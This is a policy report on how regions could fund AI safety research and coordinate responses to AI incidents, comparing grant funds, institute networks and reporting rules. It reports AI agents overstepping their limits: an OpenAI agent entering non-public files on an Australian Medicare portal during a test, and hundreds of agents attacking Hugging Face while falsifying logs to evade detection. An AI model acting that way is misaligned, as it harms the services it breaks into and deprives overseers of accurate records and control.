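The fund could discourage carelessness by setting minimum security standards, such as tested backups, an up-to-date list of the AI agents that can access critical systems, and logs that an attacker cannot erase. The EU similarly requires associated countries to describe their preparations every year and show that they are adequate.

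If the standards are too strict, however, they will exclude the members that most need help. The fund could reduce a larger payment instead of refusing it. For example, a member that failed its last security check might get $16 million instead of $20 million. The fund should make this reduction only if it had already offered the member money and time to fix the problem. The first payment should not depend on the check, because patients should not have to wait for officials to settle a dispute about backups.

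A member might also refuse a claim because it has quarrelled with the applicant. The EU allows political considerations when associated countries ask for help. The help must fit the EU's policy towards the country, and the Council can withdraw access if relations change. This is understandable when the EU is paying to help a non-member, but it would make the promise of help much less credible in a fund to which every member contributes. The agreement should list the permitted grounds for refusal, and foreign policy should not be one of them. It should also require members that vote against a claim to publish their reasons, so that a government refusing for political reasons would at least have to defend a different explanation in public.

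Recipients should keep the fund's money in a separate account to guard against misuse, and auditors should check what the recipients buy. Checks on grant recipients are not always done. According to Eunews, the European Court of Auditors found that some recipients of EU cybersecurity grants assessed who owned and controlled the organisations they passed money to, but the responsible EU body did not verify these assessments. Services are harder to steal than cash, but a government could still direct experts to a politically favoured agency instead of a hospital.

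ENISA's secrecy about its users is partly justified, since an attacker could use a list of weak systems. But taxpayers cannot judge a fund that reveals nothing. Within six months, an AI fund could publish the amount, the type of incident, the time taken to decide and the reasons, omitting the victim's name if publishing it would be dangerous. It should publish refusals in the same way, because a pattern of refusals would be an early sign that members had stopped trusting one another.

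## Paying for safety research together

Unlike emergency help, published research is free for outsiders to use, so each state is tempted to let others pay for it. Members can reduce this temptation by committing money for several years at a time and by spending part of it on things that mainly benefit the payers, such as training their own evaluators and writing tests in their own languages.

Good research also depends on scarce evaluators, computing power and access to models. Developers have given early access mainly to large countries' institutes. Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI* describes agreements that let the US institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test the three companies' models before release. A regional research body would have to negotiate similar access or work through a member that already has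 it.

### Three ways to organise the work

Members can give grants to researchers where they already work, build one shared laboratory, or divide the work among their national institutes. The entries in this table are judgements.

| | Common grant fund | Shared laboratory | Divided national institutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | A board sets topics and outside experts choose projects | A director reports to a board of member states | Each government runs its own institute within an agreed plan |
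| Cost | Grants and a small office | Salaries, premises and computing every year | Existing budgets and a coordinator |
| Speed | Months to choose projects, then a year or more for results | Probably years to build a full team | Months, where institutes already exist |
| Publication | Grantees publish, except for details that would help attackers | The laboratory publishes under one set of rules | Each government decides, so the most secretive can hold up joint work |
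| Main failure | Teams break up when their grants end | Members argue over the site, and hiring is slow | A member cuts its budget and leaves its task undone |

Suppose ten states together have €10 million a year. A grant fund that spent 5 per cent on administration could award 19 grants of €500,000. A laboratory that spent €4 million on computing and premises could employ 30 people at €200,000 each. If the states divided the work among institutes, a coordinating office might cost €1 million and leave €9 million for the institutes.

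Grants are the easiest way to start, because the researchers already have employers and equipment. A laboratory keeps its people together, so it would be more useful to a government that needed help in an emergency, but it has to hire them first. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 study by the Brussels think tank CFG, compares how quickly two public bodies hired staff. Within 81 days of its founding, the UK's AI safety institute had recruited people with a combined 50 years of experience at leading AI laboratories. The EU's AI Office still had no head for its AI safety unit after more than 104 days. The AI Office also has a law to enforce, so a pure research laboratory might have hired faster. CFG suggests that a joint European centre modelled on CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, might suit safety research better.

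All three models need a rule on what to keep secret. Canada's institute recommends that evaluators publish the purpose and method of a test but withhold details such as data on biological weapons or working methods of bypassing a model's safeguards, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). This is a sensible default for a regional fund too. The members should write it into their grant contracts, because otherwise a government embarrassed by a result may call it sensitive to keep it from being published.

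### The network of AI safety institutes

The international network of AI safety institutes comes closest to the third model, although its members have done more to agree on methods than to divide the work. Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, launched it at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) notes that the founding statement mentioned possible activities, such as coordinating research and exchanging tests, but set no specific goals.

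The members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. Germany and Italy signed the founding statement but did not get seats of their own. Kenya is the only member from Africa, Singapore is the only one from ASEAN, and there are none from Latin America.

In December 2025, the members met in San Diego and renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the members' long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. In the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the network describes its new focus as strengthening the science behind evaluation.

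The new name leaves out "safety", and the new purpose is narrower. The members try to agree on how to measure what an AI system does, and each government can then decide what is safe enough. This may have made it easier for the US to stay. NIST (2026), which houses CAISI, says CAISI will use the network to advocate for US interests as well as good measurement. A region that wants research on making models safer will mostly have to pay for it outside the network.

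The network's members have run three joint testing exercises. The following details are not confirmed against the institutes' original reports:

- In November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta that anyone can download. They examined its general knowledge, its abilities in several languages and whether it invented facts that were not in a document it had been given. The exercise was mainly a pilot for testing together.
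- In early 2025, Singapore coordinated tests of two downloadable models in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts about five kinds of harm, and both people and an AI model judged the answers. The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the kind of harm. The AI judge was also more reliable in some languages than in others.
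- In July 2025, the institutes tested AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the work on cyberattacks. The aim was to learn how to test agents, more than to rank them. The participants found that they needed to examine the steps an agent took as well as its final result.

The second exercise is the most useful precedent for a region. It revealed differences that a test in English would have missed, and it used models that could be tested without a developer's permission. The members could also divide the work naturally by language, since each institute could check translations that the others could not.

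The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published its first joint guidance in July 2026, twenty months after its first meeting. Its *Best Practice* (2026) covers automated tests of language models and advises evaluators on choosing tests, making results comparable and finding out the most a model can do. The members' next guidance will concentrate on agents. They may need it soon, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

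The UK AI Security Institute's account of the network's July meeting does not mention a common budget. If each member pays for its own work, the richest institutes can do the most and probably have the most influence over methods. In 2024, according to CFG, the UK institute had initial funding of £100 million, while its American counterpart had $10 million for the year. A shared budget could, for example, pay for Kenya's staff to lead an exercise rather than only take part in one.

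### Two common grant funds

The UK-led Alignment Project is the best recent example of a shared grant fund for AI safety. It pays for research on alignment, which means making AI systems reliably do what people intend. The UK AI Security Institute launched it in July 2025 with over £15 million. *The Alignment Project*, published by the institute, lists 16 backers, including the Canadian and Australian institutes, British research agencies, charities, investors and four companies: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI.

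UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes the first round:

1. More than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries.
2. The institute assessed each one for relevance, feasibility, innovation, usefulness and the ability of the team, and shortlisted 101.
3. Its staff helped the shortlisted applicants improve their plans and budgets.
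4. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals, and 60 won grants.

By then, new partners had raised the total to £27 million, or about £450,000 per project if all of it went to grants. One grant went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, for an AI system whose reasoning is easier for people to inspect. Another went to economists at Yale and MIT who are studying how rules and incentives could help control AI systems. A region with few machine-learning laboratories may still have good economists or mathematicians, so a broad call like this gives the region more people to choose from.

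The process took three months longer than planned, a tolerable delay for research. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* (UK AI Security Institute, 2025) gave 19 November 2025 as the target date for decisions, sixteen weeks after the launch. The institute announced the awards on 20 February 2026, although some applicants may have heard earlier.

The bigger problem is continuity. DSIT's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, a press release from the UK's technology ministry, promised a second round in the summer of 2026. The programme had 16 backers, but by August the UK AI Security Institute thought it was unlikely to run a similar one that year. It still expected to offer other academic grants. A regional fund that depends on a host institute should get a written commitment to several rounds.

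OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of the Alignment Project's money. According to BusinessToday's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, OpenAI said its contribution would not influence how the institute selected projects. OpenAI's assurance is fairly credible because a government body was already running the selection. A donor could still influence the research by threatening not to give again, which is another reason to limit any one donor's share.

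The UK institute also has a smaller Challenge Fund, which gives researchers in any country £50,000 to £200,000. The planned steps in the UK AI Security Institute's *Grants* add up to about eight to ten weeks from application to decision. The fund normally pays monthly in arrears, after researchers report on their progress. That protects taxpayers, but a small university in a poor country may be unable to pay salaries while it waits. A regional fund should pay such grantees in advance.

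The industry-backed AI Safety Fund has had a harder time. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, which founded an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, set up the fund with several philanthropic partners in October 2023. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* puts the fund's total at over $10 million. The Meridian Institute was running the fund independently of the companies when the first grants were announced in April 2024, according to Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. But Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum took over the fund.

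The fund's second call for proposals closed in January 2025, according to an earlier version of Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. The Forum announced the winners more than ten months later, on 11 December. Its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 winners, chosen from over 100 proposals, who share more than $5 million. One is Apollo Research, which is building monitors to detect agents that secretly pursue their own goals. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects that address urgent problems. It is not confirmed whether the companies will add more.

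These are useful projects, and the change of administrator does not show that the companies interfered with any of them. But an association of AI developers now manages money for research into the risks of its own members' models. A regional fund could avoid this by naming a second independent administrator from the start, in case the first closes.

### An interim institution paid for by philanthropy

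Charities could also pay for an institution directly. In September 2024, Harris and Deb (2024), in *Philanthropy’s Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution*, proposed that one or more philanthropists give tens of millions of dollars for a body with 50 to 60 experts in one place. It would run for three years and might then pass to the UN. Their argument has four steps:

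1. AI is developing faster than governments can regulate it.
2. AI companies can move to places with looser rules, so countries need to act together.
3. Agreeing on a new intergovernmental body could take years.
4. Philanthropists can decide quickly and accept more risk than governments, so they should pay for a temporary body in the meantime.

The estimated cost is plausible. At $200,000 a year each, 55 people would cost $33 million over three years, not counting computing and travel. However, the institution would mainly help governments write compatible rules and standards and, to a lesser extent, coordinate research. A region that wanted a safety laboratory for the same price would have to cut most of that work.

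The main objection is accountability, since voters can remove a government that funds the wrong research but not a billionaire who does. Harris and Deb acknowledge that philanthropic wealth is never apolitical, and they want checks on the funders' power. They call the institution "interim" because they think it would need a democratic mandate to succeed in the long run. Deb worked for Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation, so he had some interest in a larger role for philanthropy.

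Harris and Deb's two precedents show how much the funding arrangements matter. Ted Turner, the founder of CNN, pledged $1 billion to UN causes in 1997, and UN officials oversee how the UN uses the money. The Gates Foundation gave the WHO $531 million in 2018–19, second only to the United States. That was about 9 per cent of the WHO's budget, based on the figures Harris and Deb cite, so losing this one private donor would hurt. A promise to hand an institution over after three years also gives the public no control during that time, when the staff would be choosing the methods their successors inherit.

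The case for speed has weakened as well. Harris and Deb wrote when no intergovernmental body for AI governance existed, and there are now several. As of December 2026, there was no evidence that anyone had founded the interim institution. Philanthropy may be more useful for smaller, faster grants. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) offers around $10 million for work on how countries other than the US and China can make AI safer, such as by serving as independent evaluators. The foundation promises a final decision within eight weeks.

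### How much money there is

EU spending is the hardest to count. In 2025, the AI Office invited bids for technical help with AI safety, worth roughly €9 million, though that figure is unconfirmed. Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, also pays for work on "trustworthy" AI, but that term includes privacy and fairness, and there is no confirmed total for safety research. Much larger sums go to other purposes. The Brussels Times' *AU–EU partnership targets AI for tackling health, food security, and sustainability* mentions RAISE, an EU initiative that promotes the use of AI in science rather than research on making AI safe.

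The table keeps these purposes apart. Indented rows are parts of the sum above them.

| Money | Amount | Year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Safety research** | | | |
| Alignment Project, after new partners joined | £27m | 2026 | UK AI Security Institute |
| – at launch | Over £15m | 2025 | UK AI Security Institute |
| – from OpenAI | £5.6m | 2026 | UK AI Security Institute |
| UK Challenge Fund | £50,000–200,000 per project | 2025 | UK AI Security Institute |
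| AI Safety Fund | Over $10m | 2023 | Frontier Model Forum |
| – second round | Over $5m | 2025 | Frontier Model Forum |
| EU AI Office tender | About €9m | 2025 | Not confirmed |
| **Safety mixed with standards, policy or enforcement** | | | |
| UK institute, initial funding | £100m | Reported 2024 | CFG |
| US institute | $10m | 2024/25 | CFG |
| EU AI Office, initial budget | €46.5m | 2024 | CFG |
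| Canadian institute, five years | C$50m | 2024–29 | CFG |
| Singapore's Digital Trust Centre, set-up grant | S$50m | 2022 | CFG |
| Interim institution, proposed | Tens of millions of dollars | 2024 | Harris and Deb |
| Call for work on middle powers | About $10m | 2026 | Astralis Foundation |
| **General AI or science** | | | |
| EU computing centres | About €30bn | 2026 | The Brussels Times |
| African–European research cooperation, all subjects | About €6bn | Reported 2026 | The Brussels Times |

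The rows cover different periods, so adding them together would be misleading, but the money for Europe's computing centres is roughly a thousand times the Alignment Project's total. A government that describes such spending as a contribution to AI safety should have to show which part of it pays for safety research. Safety research funding is also small enough for a regional fund to make a difference. Ten states paying €1 million each could match the AI Safety Fund's initial budget in one year.

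### When members want their money back

Finance ministries often ask that their country's researchers and companies receive contracts worth what the country paid into a joint fund. The European Space Agency has long had such a rule. The rule makes contributions easier to defend at home, but it can force a fund to reject better proposals.

Suppose three states, A, B and C, pay €5 million, €3 million and €2 million into a fund that will award ten grants of €1 million. Reviewers score every proposal out of 100. The best ten include seven from A, three from B and none from C. The two lowest-ranked of those ten, both from A, scored 80 and 78. C's best two proposals scored 60 and 55.

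| Rule | What changes | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Best proposals win | Nothing | 0 |
| Each state gets back at least half | C's best proposal replaces A's weakest winner | 18 |
| Each state gets back everything | C's best two replace A's weakest two winners | 43 |
| C leaves the fund | The fund can afford only eight grants | 158 |

Full return is worse than choosing on merit, but in this example it is much better than losing C's money. It falls further short of choosing on merit when good researchers are concentrated in a few countries. The Alignment Project's 60 grants went to projects in only eight countries, according to DSIT. If each of the 42 countries with applicants had been entitled to a grant, at least 34 of the 60 would have gone to countries that won none.

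Canada used a mild version of the rule. CIFAR, the research institute that channelled the country's contribution to the Alignment Project, reserved up to $1 million for Canadian research (CIFAR, 2025). This probably did little harm, since Canada has many strong AI researchers and the sum was a small part of the total. The same condition would do much more harm if a country with only three qualified researchers insisted on it.

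The members of a regional fund could promise each state at least half of what it pays in, measured over five years so that no single funding round has to meet the target. They could also count training places, computing time and tests in a state's languages as part of the return. A state with few researchers would then get something it needs, and reviewers could still reject its weak proposals.

### What a region can add

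Regional money is best spent on research that nobody else will do. For example, a health ministry deciding whether to let a chatbot advise patients in Khmer needs a test that a leading institute in London or Washington has little reason to run. According to the UK AI Security Institute, France's institute advises evaluators with limited resources to ask first what decision a test will inform and what result would change it. The French institute also suggests starting with light tests and going deeper only if they find something.

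A region can also test AI systems as its own hospitals and agencies use them. Singapore's institute has published advice on evaluating a whole system, including its data and users, not just the model inside it. A hospital can permit tests on its own system even if the developer will not share an unreleased model. The results would help responders later, because they would already know how the system behaves.

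Training is probably the safest investment. If sending an evaluator to a leading institute for a year costs €100,000, a region could train ten people a year for €1 million. Some will leave for AI companies, so the fund could require everyone it trains to work for a public body in the region for two years or repay part of the cost. It should also offer them interesting work when they return, because people who are only waiting for their contract to end are unlikely to do good research.

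A regional scheme does harm when it divides scarce evaluators among too many institutions. Suppose a region has 30 qualified evaluators, and a serious evaluation of an advanced model takes a team of eight. If they were split among ten national institutes, no institute could do an evaluation alone, whereas three centres with ten evaluators each could do three at once. A new laboratory that hired half of the 30 away from national institutes would add no evaluators to the region, and it could leave some governments with nobody to call in an emergency.

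At an African–European meeting in October 2026, participants also called for linking existing research facilities more closely instead of duplicating them, according to The Brussels Times. They were discussing AI in science generally, but the advice applies even more to safety research, where qualified staff are scarce. Most regions should therefore begin with a grant fund and a training programme, and pay two or three existing institutes to act as centres for the rest. A shared laboratory makes sense once the region has more trained evaluators than those centres can employ, or if a developer agrees to give the laboratory access that it refuses to give members separately.

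## Responding to an AI incident alongside global bodies

A response team cannot help until someone tells it about an incident. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent reached non-public files on a portal for statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice and at least another 29 to tell the government. Its message then took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. A regional team could have shortened some of these delays, but not the longest one, which was the time OpenAI took to notice.

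### From first report to review

The table shows how a response could work if each member state has a national authority for AI incidents, the regional fund has a team on call, and a global body runs a staffed desk. No global body runs such a desk yet, so for now the regional team would also have to do the desk's work.

| Step | Developer | National authority | Regional team | Global body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
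| First report, within an hour | Sends one notice to all three of the others | Names an official to lead | Phones to check that someone has read the notice | Gives the case a number that everyone uses |
| Containment, same day | Stops the agent and preserves its logs | Orders affected services to disconnect if necessary | Advises, and sends specialists if asked | Asks other developers if the source is unknown |
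| Warning, same day | Looks for other victims | Warns its own hospitals and agencies | Warns the other members | Warns other regions |
| Repair, days or weeks | Gives technical help | Decides which services restart first | Pays the first money and sends contractors | None |
| Investigation, weeks | Hands over its logs | Establishes what happened on its systems | Assesses any larger claim | Finds an independent institute to study the model |
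| Review, within six months | Reports what it has changed | Publishes the findings | Corrects its own procedures | Passes the lessons to other regions |

The national authority leads the response because only it can order a hospital to disconnect its computers. The developer may be the only one able to stop the agent, so finding the right developer is urgent.

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that it had been attacked, four days before OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents. If a global desk had immediately asked every major developer to check its agents, it might have saved up to four days. But the first answer could have been wrong, because nearly 700 agents took part and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. The desk should therefore ask developers what they checked, and ask again as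 evidence arrives.

### What developers must report

The OECD's common reporting format sets no deadline. It has 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory, in eight groups that cover the incident, the harm, the people affected, the economic setting, the data, the model, its task and any other information. These details have not been confirmed against the OECD's text.

A hospital should not have to complete a long form before it gets help with a suspected AI incident. In the first call, the national authority mainly needs to know which service is affected, whether the agent is still active, why anyone suspects AI and whom to call back. The authority can complete the OECD form within a week, so that other countries can compare the case with their own.

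The EU's AI Act, which obliges developers to report, calls an incident serious if it leads to any of the following:

- death or serious harm to health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. The table gives the new dates. The deadlines come from the Act and its voluntary code of practice as first adopted, and have not been confirmed against the texts in force in December 2026.

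| AI system | Who receives the report | Deadline after the provider becomes aware | Date of application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most capable general-purpose models | The EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" under the Act. The code gives 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm | 2 August 2025, with Commission enforcement from 2 August 2026. Models already on the market have until 2 August 2027 |
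| High-risk uses, such as hiring and access to public services | The authority in the country where the incident happened | 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other cases | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as machinery | The same | The same | 2 August 2028 |

If an incident like the Medicare one had happened in Europe, these rules might not have covered it. OpenAI could have argued that its agent caused none of the listed harms and was part of an internal test. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) criticises the Act because almost every category requires harm. A developer may see its model help someone with a weapon but never learn whether anybody used it.

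Other deadlines are shorter. New York's law allows about 72 hours, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*. *AIs’ threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes 24 hours for notifying a US government agency, drawing on American rules for aviation, nuclear power and dangerous biological research. Even a day may be too long. Tony Burke, Australia's home affairs minister, said the time between someone detecting a software weakness and someone exploiting it had fallen from about two and a half years to about 10 hours, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

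Many countries have no working system for reporting AI incidents. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) found that fewer than 30 per cent of the 24 countries assessed, or at most seven, had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. A regional fund could make such a system a condition of membership and help poorer members pay for it.

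### When an incident needs an international response

A global desk that received every AI failure would soon overlook the important ones. Gomez and colleagues propose eight criteria for sorting them:

1. AI was a cause of the incident, with a stated level of confidence.
2. No exclusion applies, such as one for military systems.
3. The model helped with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, somebody copied its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) without permission, or its developer lost control of it.
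4. The incident shares a cause with earlier ones, in which case responders assess them together.
5. The harm is severe or catastrophic.
6. Containing the incident requires international coordination.
7. Permanent damage in one country has effects in others.
8. A near miss revealed a weakness that other systems or countries share.

An incident that meets the third criterion needs an international response even if nobody has been harmed. So does a severe incident that takes several countries to contain. A less serious incident leads to an alert if it matters across borders or reveals a common weakness, so that governments can share information or offer help. National authorities handle the rest.

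Gomez and colleagues tested the criteria on ten incidents. Five met the criteria for an international response, two for an alert and three for neither. One of those three was an alleged plot to use ricin, a poison, though many governments would probably want to hear about such a plot anyway. The same team designed and applied the criteria, so the results don't show much about whether officials under pressure would agree.

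The criteria work least well for harm that builds up gradually. OpenAI has estimated that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Counting that as a single incident would mean a permanent alert. Gomez and colleagues suggest issuing an alert only when the rate, severity or distribution of such harm changes abnormally, much as banks monitor fraud.

Both 2026 cases happened after the test. The Hugging Face attack would probably have needed an international response under the third criterion, since OpenAI had lost control of its agents. The Medicare breach is less clear. It looks like an alert on its own, but the fourth criterion might link it to the Hugging Face attack and make both more serious. Gomez and Machado point out in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* that any such rule depends on who has the data at each stage.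 For weeks, OpenAI had the only known record of the Medicare breach.

The threshold for a warning should be much lower than the threshold for a payment. A fund that paid only when a hospital had been down for 12 hours would have owed Australia nothing, which seems right for an incident that ministers called minor. But the fund's other members would still have wanted a warning so they could check their own health portals.

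### Proposals for a response centre

The opinion article *The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency* calls for a global coordinator, common triggers and a basic severity scale. It defines an emergency as an event that risks severe harm across borders and is too big for any one country to handle. The response could begin before anyone proves that AI was the cause, as could a regional fund's first payment.

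*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a study from the London think tank Chatham House, suggests relying more on existing bodies. It proposes that the UN's office for digital technologies write procedures for cross-border incidents, and that governments give AI safety institutes a formal role in crises. This would probably be quicker than founding a new centre, but most of the institutes would need more staff and a mandate to work at night.

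*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes a registry of response plans. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and governments would each say what they would do in a given scenario, what would make them act and what resources they would commit. A public authority would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. Participants could also post bonds that they would lose if they failed to act as promised. Mengesha expects resistance because companies prefer not to commit in advance. A region could start without bonds by asking its own hospitals, agencies and main AI suppliers for two-page plans.

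These proposals are mainly about coordination, so even if a global centre opened, a region would still need people to repair its computers.

The United States and China are planning a separate communication channel for AI incidents. The White House announced the plan on 25 September 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that the announcement gave no start date and did not specify which incidents would qualify or what each side would disclose. On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still described the channel as a plan, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026).

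Experts who spoke to VOA differed on the threshold. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought an agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country might be enough. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that closed a hospital. The Medicare breach would meet Triolo's threshold but not Chan's. Triolo also noted that both countries would first need to make their own companies report incidents.

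The channel could help other regions if Washington and Beijing shared its warnings. They have not publicly promised to, and may want to keep some incidents secret. A regional fund should ask both governments for these warnings but should not design its response to depend on them.

### The Medicare breach under three designs

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. The breach is usually dated 18 June, which is correct in American time, but it was already early on 19 June in Australia. The dates below are Australian:

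1. On 19 June, the agent was researching medical spending for an internal test when it got into the portal.
2. By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident during a review of past tests.
3. At 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, OpenAI emailed a public inbox for security tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. This was 83 days after the breach, or 84 if the count starts from the American date.
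4. Agency staff found the email almost 36 hours later, during a daily check.
5. On 15 September, they confirmed that the portal had a weakness.
6. Nine days after the email arrived, the news reached the prime minister's office, the national cybersecurity coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute.
7. On 24 September, the government told the public.

If Australia had belonged to a regional fund, OpenAI could have notified the regional team first, a global desk first, or both at once. The table covers the case where both have staff on duty at all hours and up-to-date phone numbers.

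| Delay | What happened | Regional notice first | Global notice first | Both at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach to discovery by OpenAI | Up to 54 days | No change | No change | No change |
| Discovery to notice | At least 29 days | No change without a deadline | No change without a deadline | No change without a deadline |
| Notice to an Australian official reading it | Almost 36 hours | Under an hour | A few hours, if the desk has to find the right office | Under an hour |
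| Reading to the prime minister's office | About a week | About a day | About a day | About a day |
| Notice to a warning for other regions | Not known | Depends on when the regional team passes it on | Same day | Same day |

News of the breach took about 92 days to reach the prime minister's office. Better routing could have cut the last nine days to one, for a total of 84. A rule giving OpenAI 72 hours to report would have saved another 26 days, bringing the total down to 58. Of those 58 days, 54 passed before OpenAI had recorded the breach, so no duty to notify could have shortened that period.

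Simultaneous notice is the best of the three designs because Australia would hear quickly and other regions would not have to wait for the regional team. Its main risk is that each body assumes the other has phoned the government. The rules should make the regional team responsible for the call and have the global desk check an hour later that it was made.

No design helps if a developer does not report an incident it knows about. According to HeadTopics, Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email, but OpenAI did not formally notify the government until later. It is not known whether Altman knew about the breach when they met. OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. A developer could avoid such a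 delay by sending an early notice marked "unconfirmed" and correcting it later.

At the time, Australia let companies decide whether to disclose such incidents. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have since told the Australian parliament that they would welcome mandatory reporting. In November, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review, including a new regulator and a reporting deadline, though it had not said what the deadline would be. Companies that report on time would get some protection from penalties, which is reasonable as long as they still have to repair the damage.

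Shortening the first 54 days requires noticing the incident sooner. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would ask why government systems had missed it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). A regional fund could pay for better monitoring of old portals like the one that was hacked. Developers could also search their past tests for similar behaviour after every serious incident. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in such a search, which it began after the Hugging Face attack.

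### Agreeing on the facts

A notice sent to several bodies is more likely to leak. Australian officials already worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready. The first warning to other countries should therefore describe what to look for without naming the victim. Only the responders need the victim's logs, and only the developer and one trusted institute may need details of the model.

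Companies' contracts can also keep evidence from investigators. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* summarises a discussion in which experts warned that confidentiality clauses often stop developers, who know how a model works, and their customers, who see what it does, from sharing this information. Members of a fund could require their hospitals to buy AI services only under contracts that allow disclosure to responders.

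Officials can give conflicting accounts even without a leak. Albanese said the agent might have interacted with three other websites, including that of the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Marles called those contacts "entirely normal". The later reconstruction says the agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from the institute. That attempt was hardly normal, though Marles may have been right that the agent obtained only public information there.

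The national authority could prevent some of this by publishing one short statement that separates what it has confirmed from what it suspects. The regional team, the global body and the developer would refer to that statement and give two hours' notice before adding anything. If they still disagree, they should say so openly. The developer must remain free to warn other victims if the government is slow.

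Duplicate requests waste the time of the people trying to stop the agent. If ten governments, a regional team and a global desk each sent 20 questions to a developer, the developer would have 240 to answer, many of them the same. They could use one shared list, as long as each government can still demand evidence under its own law. Just Security describes how authorities in many places acted separately when Grok, a chatbot, produced sexual images of people without their consent, although almost everyone agreed that the images were unacceptable.

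The final report should separate what happened from why the agent behaved as it did. The national authority is best placed to establish what happened on its own systems, with help from the regional team. An independent institute should examine why the agent behaved as it did, because the developer has an interest in the answer and the national authority may lack the expertise. The authority and the institute should each sign their own findings and record any disagreement. The agreement should also specify who refers a possible crime to the police. According to HeadTopics, the Australian Federal Police had opened no investigation into the Medicare breach because nobody had formally reported a crime.

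### Whether to rely on existing institutions

Drawing on three cases, Wilkinson and colleagues argue that crisis responses lead to better governance when they build on existing institutions, expertise and monitoring.

In the financial crisis of 2007–08, central banks and finance ministries used emergency powers they already had to lend to banks and guarantee their debts. Governments then turned an existing forum into the Financial Stability Board, which still monitors risks to the financial system. But poorer countries had little say in the new rules, which is a good reason for a region of small states to agree with global bodies on its role before an AI crisis.

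In May 2017, WannaCry, a malicious program that locked people's files and demanded a ransom, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre had only recently opened, but its expertise allowed it to coordinate the British response. Still, some hospital trusts shut down their own systems because central advice came too late, and it was an independent researcher who stopped the program from spreading. An AI response team should therefore have a way to hear from outside experts it doesn't already know.

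The COVID-19 pandemic is the hardest case for the claim. Despite the WHO's long experience and binding rules, governments responded separately and competed for vaccines. Wilkinson and colleagues say this happened because the WHO was already weak and could not enforce its rules. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the claim harder to test. If every institution that fails counts as too weak, no failure can be evidence against relying on existing institutions.

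The study also focuses more on whether crises lead to lasting reform than on how quickly responders stop the harm, and one can happen without the other. After WannaCry, the UK reformed its own crisis system, but little new international governance followed.

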